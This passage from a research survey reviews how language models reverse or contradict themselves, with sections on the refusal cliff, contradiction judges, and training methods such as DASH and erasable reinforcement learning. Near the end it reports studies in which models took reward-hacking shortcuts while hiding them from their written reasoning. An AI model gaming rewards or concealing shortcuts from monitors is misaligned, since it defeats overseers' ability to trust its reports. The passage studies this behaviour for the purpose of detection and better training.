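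These requests were unusual because they were chosen as cases where the trace decided the outcome. For a typical harmful request, the outcome may be settled before the trace begins. Ten continuations also give only a rough estimate for any one trace, with a standard deviation of up to 16 percentage points. The averages over 32 requests are more reliable.

### The refusal cliff

In some reasoning models, an internal signal associated with refusal stays high through most of the reasoning trace, then drops in the last few tokens before the answer. These tokens are largely the fixed marker that closes the reasoning. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) named this drop the refusal cliff in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*. It was clear in models that often complied with harmful requests, but better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

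Yin and colleagues read the signal with a probe that turns the internal state *h* into a score between 0 and 1:

refusal score = σ(W·h + b)

Training sets the weights *W* and the constant *b*, and σ maps the result into that range. The researchers trained the probe on 256 examples, using the state at the last token of each. The refusals came from a set of harmful requests, and the other examples from ordinary chat. The probe classified more than 95 percent of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then applied it at every token of the trace.

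The probe may have learned to detect harmful topics rather than a tendency to refuse, because its two groups of examples differ in subject as well as in outcome. If so, the long plateau of high scores would mean that the model represents the request as harmful, which is compatible with answering it.

Yin and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment in which they identified attention heads that lowered the score at the end of the trace and switched some of them off. Switching off 3 percent was enough to bring the rate of harmful answers below 10 percent. Those heads therefore affect whether the model refuses, but the experiment doesn't show that the score measures an intention. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that switching off heads can disturb other abilities and that a model may compensate for the loss.

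Work by Yamaguchi and colleagues also suggests that no single signal fully captures refusal in a reasoning model. When they removed the direction that best separated refusal from compliance, harmful compliance rose in all four models, but less reliably than in models without reasoning traces. Scores on harmless reasoning tasks also typically fell by 5 to 30 percent.

A refusal cliff is a reversal only if the model writes in its trace that it will decline. Otherwise the change is internal, like the shifts in an answer trajectory that never appear in the text. The finding may still explain traces in which the model correctly identifies a request as harmful and then complies.

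Yin and colleagues also used the cliff to choose training examples, selecting the 700 with the largest drops from a set of about 40,000. Training on these 700 cut harmful replies from 32.0 to 5.0 percent in one 8-billion-parameter model, while training on the full set cut them to 2.5 percent. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell by 1.0 point with the 700 examples and 2.0 points with the full set.

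### Turning back partway through

A model's internal states can indicate that its reply is harmful even as the model continues it. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues recorded internal states at different points in harmful and harmless replies. The two kinds were hard to tell apart at the start. They became easier to separate as the replies went on, but only when the researchers inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the state there. A simple classifier using those states reached over 99.5 percent accuracy. States at the last ordinary token were a much poorer guide.

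This resembles GPT-4's ability to reject its own false claims in a new session. The model has the information but does not use it as it continues the reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses the marker in two ways. In the first, the software periodically copies the unfinished reply, adds the marker to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the software shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply. The second method applies the classifier to the model's internal state at the marker, without generating the extra tokens.

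The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The last column uses XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words.

| Method | Harmful replies refused or stopped | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery examples | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
| Marker, then a short continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
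| Marker, then a classifier | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

In the last column, the first two rows count the model's own refusals, while the last two count false alarms by the check, which would add to those refusals. The low figures in that column therefore do not mean that the checks stopped the model from refusing needlessly.

Each classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory, however long the reply is. A separate safety model took nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes for a 10,000-token reply. The classifier needs access to the model's internal state. With either method, some harmful text may reach the user before the reply is stopped, and both methods depend on the operator leaving the check on.

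In these cases, the software prompts the reversal. Without the marker, even Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. Inserting the marker raised the refusal rate to over 95 percent, even after 500 tokens.

### Needless refusals and interrupted answers

Training a model to back out of harmful answers could also make it abandon harmless requests. To address this, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, trained models to recover in both directions. They began some traces for harmful requests with unsafe reasoning, and some for harmless requests with reasoning that led towards refusal. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reaching a suitable answer despite the bad start.

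With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, standard reinforcement learning produced safe answers in 79.2 percent of cases when the trace began with unsafe reasoning. The two-way training raised this to 98.7 percent. The helpfulness score on XSTest also rose, from 78.0 to 91.9, slightly above the original model's 90.4. Maths scores and reply length stayed about the same. Mixing in ordinary starts mattered because the model became worse at starting safely by itself when every harmful request in training began with bad reasoning.

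Some deployed systems also use an external filter to cut off replies, so the model never writes a withdrawal. In *GlobeBench* (2026), a test of how well models simulate environments in text, the provider's filter blocked 3,696 replies from four Claude models, and only 24 of those contained any partial text. The share was higher on medical exam questions in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026), where 39 of 305 refused replies (12.8 percent) already contained substantial clinical reasoning when the system blocked them.

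## Detecting reversals

The simplest way to find reversals in a finished reply is to search for phrases such as "wait" and "scratch that". This misses most unmarked contradictions, so a detector has to compare what different sentences mean.

### A second sentence for the same place

An early method compared each sentence a model wrote with an alternative that was not in its text. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, had four models write encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. A small program reduced each sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "He; was born; August 15, 1955". The researchers removed the object and had the model write a new sentence to fill the gap, showing it only the text before the original sentence. A judge model then explained whether the two sentences conflicted and answered yes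 or no.

ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, but gave the year as 1960 in the alternative version. The correct year was 1957. The repair step removed the disputed date and left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States." It revised each text three times, then deleted any sentence that the judge still flagged.

The share of sentences that contradicted an alternative sentence ranged from 15.7 percent for GPT-4 to 22.9 percent for the small open model Vicuna-13B. When ChatGPT judged its own text, 84.2 percent of its flags were correct (precision), and it flagged 83.2 percent of the real contradictions (recall). The repair removed 89.5 percent of ChatGPT's contradictions with almost no loss of information, but detection alone used 79 times as many tokens as writing the text.

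These percentages measure conflicts between a reply's sentences and alternatives that never appeared in it, so they are not rates of reversal. A reply could be consistent even if every sentence conflicted with its alternative. The method mainly shows where a model's knowledge is unreliable. Detecting reversals requires comparing sentences at different positions in a reply, which Mündler and colleagues left to future work.

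### Judges that read the whole text

Newer judges read the whole text at once and need no alternative sentences. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 1,646 texts, 538 of which contained a contradiction. Some were news, Wikipedia and story documents with a contradiction inserted, and the rest were step-by-step reasoning. One judge, gpt-6-sol, is a general language model, and the other five serve as "decision models", which choose between fixed labels and give a probability for each.

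Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of contradictory texts that a judge flags and the share of consistent texts that it passes. Guessing scores 50 percent.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Cost for all 1,646 texts | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 77.1% | $4.48 | 2.2 seconds |
| pplx | 73.3% | $0.03 | 0.3 seconds |
| jev | 69.0% | $0.07 | 0.3 seconds |
| gpt-6-luna | 67.0% | $0.14 | 0.3 seconds |
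| clef | 61.3% | $0.34 | 0.5 seconds |
| d1 | 58.5% | $0.05 | 0.3 seconds |

Checking for contradictions now takes few resources but is still unreliable. The jev model missed 49 percent of the contradictions in documents and 81 percent of those in step-by-step reasoning, so when it finds none in a reasoning trace, that is only weak evidence that the trace is consistent.

### Conditions for a hard contradiction

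A judge also needs a clear definition of what to look for. Wang and colleagues wrote one for PatternEval, their benchmark for models that can answer with or without thinking first. Two passages form a hard contradiction only if they meet all of these conditions:

- They concern the same object, quantity or conclusion.
- They apply under the same conditions, at the same time and by the same measure.
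- They cannot both be true.
- The reply does not withdraw either one or offer it as a mere alternative.
- Both still stand as claims in the answer.

Suppose a user asks when the last train home leaves on Saturday, and a model replies: "The last train on Saturday leaves at 10:40 pm. On Sundays the last one leaves at 9:10 pm. If you miss the 10:40, you can take the 11:15."

10:40 and 9:10 are both times for the last train, but on different days. They fail the second condition, so they don't contradict each other.

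The first and third sentences contradict each other. Both concern Saturday night, when the 10:40 runs, and the 10:40 cannot be the last train if another leaves at 11:15. The reply withdraws neither sentence, and a traveller could act on either, so the judge should record a contradiction and quote both passages.

If the third sentence had been "Sorry, the last one on Saturday is actually the 11:15", the reply would have withdrawn its first answer, and the judge should record no contradiction. PatternEval would still count this as a failure under a separate label, "chain-of-thought leakage", which covers working and self-correction in the final answer.

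### Rates with and without thinking

PatternEval has 2,415 prompts, each pairing an image with a question. Wang and colleagues chose prompts that tend to provoke failures, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary use. The judge model, Seed-2.0-Pro, received only the visible answer, not any separate reasoning trace.

| Model | Contradictions, without thinking | Contradictions, with thinking | Visible working, without thinking |
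|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% | 32.22% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.66% | 0.17% | 25.71% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 9.83% | 1.08% | 2.12% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% | 18.93% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.37% | 1.09% | 42.07% |

Thinking made contradictions rarer in most models, but not in Kimi-K2.5 or the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B. The average contradiction rate across all 25 models, with and without thinking, was 2.74 percent.

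The contradiction columns leave out many reversals because the judge counts conflicting statements in visible working only as leakage. Leakage also includes harmless narration such as "let me look first", so adding the two columns would not give a rate of reversals.

The smallest percentages are also uncertain because the judge makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues had people label 2,500 separate replies and compared several judges' labels with theirs. Seed-2.0-Pro did best on contradictions, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 62.5 percent, but only 53.7 percent of its contradiction flags were correct. For leakage, every judge had an F1 score above 90 percent.

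False alarms matter more when contradictions are rare. If 10 of 1,000 replies are contradictory, and a judge catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 990, it will report about 18 contradictions, more than half of them false. GPT-5.5's rate of 0.14 percent with thinking is about three replies, compared with about eleven for Claude Opus 4.8, so its lead may not be real.

### Training against the benchmark's failures

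Wang and colleagues also trained two small models to avoid these failures. In reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second model reduced the reward for a correct answer by 0.02 for a contradiction and 0.05 for visible working or repetition, up to 0.1 in total. The table shows the share of replies with a contradiction when the models answered without thinking.

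| Model | Before training | Rewarded only for correct answers | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 12.96% | 13.83% | 11.01% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.65% | 9.91% | 10.85% |

The penalties slightly reduced contradictions in the smaller model, but contradictions became more frequent in the larger one. The penalties were better at reducing visible working, which fell from 23.44 to 17.23 percent in the larger model.

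The small penalty may explain the weak effect on contradictions. The training software checked only 60 percent of replies, so a correct reply with a contradiction lost at most 0.012 points on average, while a wrong answer lost a full point. The second model also missed some contradictions and flagged some that weren't there. Because each model had only one training run, chance could explain some of the difference between them.

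### Finding the sentences that conflict

A bare verdict that a long reply contradicts itself leaves the reader to find the conflict. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, measured how well models identify the sentences responsible. They used three measures:

- Evidence hit is 1 if the model quotes every inconsistent sentence, and 0 otherwise.
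- Evidence recall is the share of the inconsistent sentences that it quotes.
- Evidence precision is the share of its quoted sentences that are inconsistent.

If a document has two inconsistent sentences and a model quotes one of them along with three consistent ones, the hit is 0, the recall is 50 percent and the precision is 25 percent. Quoting the whole document would give perfect hit and recall scores but very low precision.

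Tan and colleagues also proposed a method called redact-and-retry. The model quotes the sentences it identifies as conflicting, the software deletes them, and the model searches the remaining text. This repeats until the model finds no more conflicts. A final prompt instructs the model to keep only the quotes that are truly inconsistent.

The table shows GPT-4o's results on 449 documents of about 38 sentences each, with one inconsistent sentence in each document.

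| Method | Evidence hit | Evidence precision | Sentences quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | 53.6% | 26.7% | 2.1 |
| Redact-and-retry, no final request | 63.4% | 20.3% | 6.4 |
| Redact-and-retry, with final request | 57.1% | 28.9% | 2.3 |

The low precision is partly due to the scoring. The model is instructed to quote sentences that contradict each other, but the answer key lists only the altered sentence. A model that correctly quotes both sentences therefore gets 50 percent precision.

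Finding every inconsistent sentence in a document is much harder when there are more of them. Tan and colleagues joined documents in pairs, so that each new one had two inconsistent sentences, and combined the sentences GPT-4o quoted over several requests. On average, GPT-4o found 39.3 percent of the inconsistent sentences, but it found both in only 4.6 percent of the documents.

GPT-4o also raised many false alarms. When asked once, it reported a contradiction in 39.9 percent of the consistent documents. Asking it to review its verdict cut this to 14.4 percent, but the share of inconsistent documents it missed rose from 23.7 to 33.0 percent. Newer judges may do better, though a developer still has to choose which of these errors to reduce.

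### Predicting a change from internal states

A detector that reads the model's internal state might warn of a reversal before it appears in the text. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the small model Gemma 3 4B. The researchers gave the model multiple-choice maths problems, then repeatedly sent the same short follow-up. At each turn, they recorded the internal state at the last token and trained a linear probe to predict whether the model would change its answer on the next turn. They balanced the examples so that guessing would be right half the time.

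When the follow-up was "Think again", the probe's result rose from 0.50 at the model's input to 0.89 at the third layer, then stayed about the same. With "You are wrong", it peaked at 0.58 and mostly stayed between 0.51 and 0.55, barely above chance. "Are you sure?" produced too few changes to train a probe. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper describes them as accuracy in its method but as predicted probabilities in its results, and it gives no error bars.

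These changes came between turns, so they were not reversals within a reply, and the researchers applied the probe at only one fixed point. Detecting a reversal within a reply would mean applying a probe at every sentence, with no advance information about whether a change will occur. The confidence direction that predicted whether reasoning models would stop or continue comes closer to this, because the researchers measured it inside a single trace.

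A probe for reversals may instead be detecting hard questions, on which a model is more likely to change its answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a similar possibility for probes that predict whether an answer will be correct. Once the comparison accounted for difficulty, internal states from early in the reasoning added little to predictions across different questions, but they still helped distinguish two answers to the same question. A fair test for reversals would therefore compare reversing and non-reversing replies to the same question.

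### Checking during writing or afterwards

Checks run while a model is writing have mostly looked for false statements. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes to score each sentence of a reasoning trace as the model wrote it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes caught 31 to 34 percent of the false or unsupported sentences in the first third of a trace and over 80 percent in the last third. Precision stayed at about 75 percent throughout. Early errors were rarer and left weaker signs in the model's internal state.

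This works poorly for replies that open with a mistake, because their first sentence most needs checking. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) instead labels individual tokens as the model writes them, and can stop a reply when the risk of hallucination looks high. The usual alternative, which extracts each claim and looks up evidence for it, is too slow to use while the model is writing.

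Unlike a false statement, a contradiction can't be detected until the model has written the second of two conflicting claims. Most chatbots stream their replies, so the user may have read the first claim by then. tianpan.co's *The Streaming Response That Contradicts Itself* (2026) describes a user who reads "the answer is yes", acts on it and leaves before the reply changes to no. The post compares this to a database that shows people changes it may still cancel. It gives no figures for how often users leave early.

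Tests that grade only the final answer miss this problem. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 86 percent of replies ended with the right result, but only 30 percent began with it.

The software could hold the reply back until a judge has checked all of it. According to the developer documentation for the Kimi models, a complete reply usually takes several seconds, and long or complex ones can take 10 or 20. The check would add only 0.3 seconds with pplx or about 2 seconds with gpt-6-sol. Most of the delay would come from waiting for the model to finish, so choosing pplx would save little time and miss more contradictions.

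### Where detectors go wrong

Detectors can treat an honest retraction as a fault. PatternEval excludes retractions from its contradiction count but still penalises them as leakage, although a reader who has seen a wrong answer is better off with an open correction. A detector that compares pairs of sentences without the text between them would make a worse mistake, because its input would omit the words that withdrew the first claim. Recording retractions and unmarked contradictions separately avoids both problems.

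Some contradictions escape detection because no two sentences conflict directly. If a reply puts one town north of a second, the second north of a third, and the third north of the first, any two of these statements can be true together, but not all three. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) gave models 380 contradictory sets of relations between places on a fictional map. The models could either work out how two of the places were related or point out that the set was inconsistent. GPT-4o pointed out the inconsistency in 15 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 58 percent, while the reasoning model o4-mini did so in 99 percent. For contradictions of this kind, a judge that reasons before answering seems worth the extra time.

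A reply can also recover from an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in the reasoning of models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On a set of school maths problems, 55 to 78 percent of the replies left the error in place and still gave the right answer, while fewer than 6 percent corrected it openly. A search for "wait" would miss nearly all of these conflicts between the reasoning and the answer.

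A judge can also share the writer's mistakes. If both models treat 2028 as the year after 2026, the judge will not flag a reply that relies on it. Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Liu and colleagues tried passing the best decision model's least confident verdicts to two other models. This improved the detection of factual errors, but for contradictions no such arrangement beat using pplx alone. Confidence was also a poor guide to gpt-6-sol's mistakes, since across five kinds of error it was at least 90 percent confident in 69 percent of its wrong verdicts.

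PatternEval's training result has a related weakness. Seed-2.0-Pro was one of three models that labelled the examples used to train the penalty model, and Wang and colleagues kept only examples on which all three agreed. Any mistake all three made would have stayed in the training data. Seed-2.0-Pro then graded the trained models, so some of the measured improvement could reflect its biases as a judge. People labelled the replies used to choose the judge, but the published results for the trained models depend on the judge's grades.

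## Training and design changes that reduce reversals

A remedy for one cause of reversals may do nothing for another. Lowering the temperature, for example, helps only when the model's most likely opening is the right one.

### Correcting labels and reasoning first

The simplest remedy is to correct the wrong labels that cause some answer thrashing. Most of the work is finding them, and the thrashing itself could help, because a label is worth checking when the model repeatedly derives one answer in its trace but writes another.

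Correcting labels does not help with a memorised sequence such as a variable name, because the name is correct in other code. Removing repeated copies of that code from the training text is a plausible but untested remedy, and it might make the model worse at writing the name where it belongs.

Having the model reason before it answers is the remedy for early commitment, and it removed most of GPT-4's errors on the snowballing questions. However, the user waits longer and the operator pays for more tokens. Reasoning first also lowered accuracy on questions about common misconceptions. Longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find the right answer and then abandon it.

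### Scoring each part of a trace

Ordinary reinforcement learning discourages correct reasoning when the model later abandons the answer it reached. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training applies the same advantage to every token in the attempt. If 4 of 16 attempts earn 1 for a right answer and the rest earn 0, the right attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. An attempt that reached the right answer but ended on a wrong one gets −0.58 on every token, including the tokens that led to the right answer.

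Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, proposed a method called DASH that scores the parts of a trace separately. The software searches the trace for places where the model commits to an answer, such as a boxed result or "the answer is X", and checks each one against the correct answer. These places divide the trace into segments. If *A* is the attempt's advantage, each token gets a score that depends on where its segment ends:

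- In a segment that ends in a correct answer, the score is +|*A*|·*d*. The factor *d* starts at 1 and shrinks each time the model merely confirms the same answer, so that training does not reward endless checking.
- In a segment that ends in a wrong answer, the score is −|*A*|·*w*. The factor *w* is 1 + 3*f*, where *f* is the fraction of the segment already written, up to a limit of 3. The penalty therefore grows as the model moves further from its last answer.
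- Text before the first answer gets the usual advantage if the attempt ends correctly, a small positive score if the model found the right answer and lost it, and no score if it was never right.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 24 and the answers in a trace are 48, 24, 24 and 48, in that order. With |*A*| at 0.5 and *d* halving at each confirmation, DASH gives each token +0.5 in the move from 48 to 24 and +0.25 in the confirmation. In the return to 48, the score starts at −0.5 and falls to −1.5. GRPO would give every token −0.5. DASH still gives the text before the first 48 a small positive score, so it does little to improve a model's first answer.

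DASH also gives a partial reward to a trace in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. The reward is larger if the model abandons the answer late. Such a trace ranks above one in which the model never reaches the right answer and below one that ends correctly.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on about 16,500 maths problems. Their best version combined DASH with DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes a bias related to reply length. They also switched off the growing penalty and halved the credit for correct segments. The table compares this version with DR-GRPO alone.

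| Test | Accuracy, DR-GRPO | Accuracy, DASH added | Contradictions per trace, DR-GRPO | Contradictions per trace, DASH added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 62.2% | 65.3% | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| AIME 2025 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| OlympiadBench | 66.7% | 67.6% | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Minerva Math | 53.3% | 57.4% | 1.48 | 1.29 |
| Average | 58.1% | 59.4% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The average gain is small, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points on AIME 2025. The paper's conclusion says DASH had the best accuracy on that test, but DR-GRPO alone scored higher in the paper's own results. The loss matters because Lee and colleagues found that models dropped correct answers most often on AIME 2025. However, each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the loss amounts to about one problem.

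The segment scores alone also don't explain the gain. Adding DASH to ordinary GRPO raised average accuracy from 57.0 to 57.5 percent. Without the partial reward, accuracy fell to 54.6 percent, below the model's score before any of this training. On two other models, adding DASH to GRPO raised the average by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

DASH needs questions whose answers software can check, so it suits maths and some code but not opinions or advice. The trained model scored 1.7 points lower than the original on MATH-500, an easier set of problems.

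A cruder approach is to give correct replies a bonus for being short. Lee and colleagues tried this too, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 60.5 percent before training to 58.5 percent after. They attribute the loss to weaker self-correction, which suggests that a model trained to be brief may stop making useful revisions as well as unnecessary ones.

### Why a raw count of contradictions misleads

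It is hard to tell from contradictions alone whether DASH worked. On AIME 2024, contradictions rose by 24 percent and accuracy rose by 3.1 points. On AIME 2025, contradictions rose by 33 percent, but accuracy fell. On Minerva Math, contradictions fell by 13 percent while accuracy rose by 4.1 points. Lee and colleagues write that more contradictions came with higher accuracy on three of the four tests, but their figures show this on only two, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

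The count comes from a search for phrases such as "which is impossible" and "can't be right". These phrases show that the model detected a conflict, but not whether it later resolved it. They also appear when a model rules out an idea it was only testing, which is not a reversal.

On a geometry problem about circles, the model trained with GRPO changed its approach eight times and ran out of space before reaching an answer. It used none of the listed phrases, so counting them would make its trace look better than that of the model trained with DASH. The DASH model hit four contradictions. In one, it had calculated a distance as 24 but then derived that it had to be 6, wrote that this was impossible, and went back to how the circles touch. It located the error a little over halfway through its trace and reached the correct answer, 293, in just over half the length of the GRPO trace.

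Across all correct traces, the model trained with DASH found and resolved a contradiction 0.92 times per trace, compared with 0.47 for GRPO. Compared with DR-GRPO, it also abandoned an approach 41 percent less often and wrote 14 percent fewer hedges such as "wait" and "not sure", in traces of almost the same length. The model seems to handle its mistakes better, although phrase counts can't establish that.

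Contradictions aren't a good sign in themselves, either. Before training, the model's wrong traces contained somewhat more contradictions per 100 words than its correct traces of similar length. The model makes more mistakes on hard problems, so it has more mistakes to notice, whether or not it recovers.

DASH more clearly helped with traces that keep returning to a settled answer. One problem was based on the same count of eight-digit numbers that OpenThinker3-1.5B had looped on. Before DASH training, the Nemotron model worked out the correct answer, 279, several times, but kept checking it until it reached the token limit without giving a final answer. After training, it checked once and answered 279.

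### Erasing a passage and writing it again

DASH changes how a model learns from an abandoned answer, but that answer stays in the text as the model continues writing. GPT-OSS-20B did worse with a wrong draft in its context, even after rejecting the draft. Deleting the bad passage is a more direct remedy.

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse*, built this into training as "erasable reinforcement learning". The software divides a reply into passages of fixed length, 1,024 tokens in the main set-up, and measures the model's uncertainty in each. The main ingredient is entropy,

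H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and *p* is the probability of each. If two tokens have 50 percent each, H is 0.69. If one has 99 percent and the other 1 percent, H is 0.06. The software averages H over the passage and smooths it with the values for neighbouring passages. It then adds terms for sudden swings and for the highest single value.

The software compares the passage's uncertainty with a threshold based on the model's other attempts at the same problem. Suppose those attempts have an average uncertainty of 0.40 at this stage, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the threshold is one standard deviation above the average, or 0.50. If a passage scores 0.55, the software deletes it and has the model write a new one from the same prefix. The threshold rises after each deletion, perhaps to 0.60, which makes the next version easier to accept. After a set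 number of deletions (five in the best results), the software keeps whatever the model writes.

The final reward goes only to the passages that remain, in proportion to how much attention the end of the reply pays to each.

Wang, An and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 51,000 maths problems and compared the method with four others, including GRPO. The table shows average accuracy over 32 attempts per problem.

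| Model and test | GRPO | Best of the other three methods | Erasable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 44.2% | 47.5% | 50.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 37.5% | 38.2% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 43.3% | 44.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 51.9% | 53.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 39.9% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 45.8% | 50.8% | 51.3% |

Erasable training also had the highest average accuracy on the other four tests. Its results were less consistent on the share of problems where at least one of the 32 attempts was right. On AIME 2024, that share was 76.7 percent for Qwen3-8B with erasable training, compared with 83.3 percent for the best rival. The method seems to improve a model's reliability on problems it can already solve more than it expands the range of problems it can solve.

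Accuracy depended on passage length. Qwen3-8B scored 58.3 percent on AIME 2024 with 512-token passages, but about 54 percent with passages of either 256 or 4,096 tokens. Very short passages may break up a line of reasoning, and very long ones leave an error in place for longer.

These scores measure accuracy, not how often models reverse themselves. Erasing should make some retractions unnecessary, because it removes the mistake before the model has to withdraw it. But the software deletes passages where the model is uncertain, which are not always the ones that contain an error. On the snowballing questions, GPT-4 usually assigned high probability to its wrong opening tokens, and the software would not catch such confident mistakes. It might also delete a model's doubts about a wrong answer, if the passage expressing them is uncertain enough.

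The method would be harder to use in a live chatbot, because the threshold depends on several attempts at the same problem and a user normally gets one reply. The software would also have to check each passage before showing it.

### A small model opens and a large one repairs

One system shows the first words of its reply before it can check whether they are right. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this system, designed for smartwatches and smart glasses. These devices can't run a good language model, and getting a reply from a data centre can take up to several seconds. A tiny model on the device, with 8 million to 30 million parameters, writes the first four to eight words, and a much larger model in the data centre continues from them. On a small test computer, the tiny model produced four words in 55 milliseconds.

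In effect, the device prefills the large model's reply. Without instructions, the large model might respond to the fragment or start again, so the designers instruct it to finish the sentence and continue. If the opening is wrong, the large model must correct it in one sentence and then give the full answer, which makes reversal a normal, intended way for the system to recover.

The large model corrected 3.7 percent of openings when the tiny model wrote four words, 8.4 percent at eight words and 16.4 percent at sixteen. A longer opening hides more of the delay but contains more claims that could be wrong. These rates count only corrected errors, so the true error rate is higher if the large model sometimes defended a bad opening, as GPT-4 did.

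Cheng, Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of repair. An explicit repair starts with the word "Correction:". A natural one moves away from the mistake in a bridging sentence of at most twelve words, and a humorous one treats the mistake as a deliberate detour. Fifteen people ranked examples of all three and liked the natural repairs best and the explicit ones least.

That preference is a problem for anyone who trains models on people's ratings. An explicit correction is the easiest to notice, especially for someone glancing at a watch, and the researchers recommend it where accuracy matters most. If raters score it lower, preference training could teach a model not to acknowledge its mistakes. Fifteen people choosing between short replies is weak evidence of how raters behave in general, but a developer could check whether their own raters share the preference before training on their ratings.

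### Penalising what a model admits

The main objection to training against reversals is that a model can avoid the penalty by leaving its mistakes uncorrected, without making fewer of them.

Whether a model scores higher by correcting an error or defending it depends on whether the grader knows the right answer. Suppose a correct final answer scores 1 and a retraction loses 0.1. On a maths problem, a model that opens with a wrong answer scores 0.9 if it corrects itself and 0 if it defends the error. If the grader is judging advice and can't tell that the opening was wrong, the defended error scores 1 and the correction 0.9, so even a small penalty favours defending the error.

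Google has described a small training run, which did not contribute to any released model, in which pressure on written reasoning made a model less open. A penalty for reward hacking (scoring well by a shortcut instead of doing the task) also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out the company's approach to the model's safety.

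Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests the penalty caused the drop.

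The 61 percent figure measures vocabulary, so it overstates how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning. If the 26 percent rise reflects the number of shortcuts, 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. About 11 of the original 100 went unmentioned, compared with 46 of the 126, so the number mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. On this rough estimate, most of the change came from new shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

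Google's run concerned shortcuts, so applying its result to reversals is an inference. Writing "Wait, that's wrong", like admitting a shortcut, reveals a fault that a grader might otherwise miss. But a model can hide a shortcut and keep its reward, whereas hiding a retraction often means keeping a wrong answer. The pressure to conceal is therefore probably weaker than in Google's run on maths problems, where the grader can check the answer against a key, and closer to the level in that run on questions with no answer key.

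A model may also learn to hide things even when no penalty targets admissions. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments that penalised open models for moving too far from their original predictions, a common way to keep training stable. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the task properly. DASH and erasable reinforcement learning both include this type of penalty, though DASH's is very small. A drop in written doubts after such training may therefore not mean the model is less uncertain.

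### What training should reward

Once the user has seen a wrong opening, the best remaining reply is one that openly retracts it, and training should score that reply above the alternatives. The reward that Wang and colleagues used against PatternEval's failures did nearly the opposite. It penalized visible working, which includes self-correction, more than contradiction, so a model could lose more reward by openly withdrawing an error than by leaving both answers in the reply.

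A better training target would give the most credit to a reply that is correct from the start and slightly less to one that promptly and clearly retracts an error. For example, the first could score 1 and the second 0.8 if it reaches the right answer. A reply that contradicts itself without acknowledging it could score 0.3 if it contains the right answer, and one that defends its error could score 0. The mix of replies in the earlier invented example would then average 0.64.

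Halving the rate of wrong openings raises the score to 0.82, while halving the chance that the model notices a conflict lowers it to 0.55. Both changes halve the number of retractions, so a count of retractions would not distinguish them.

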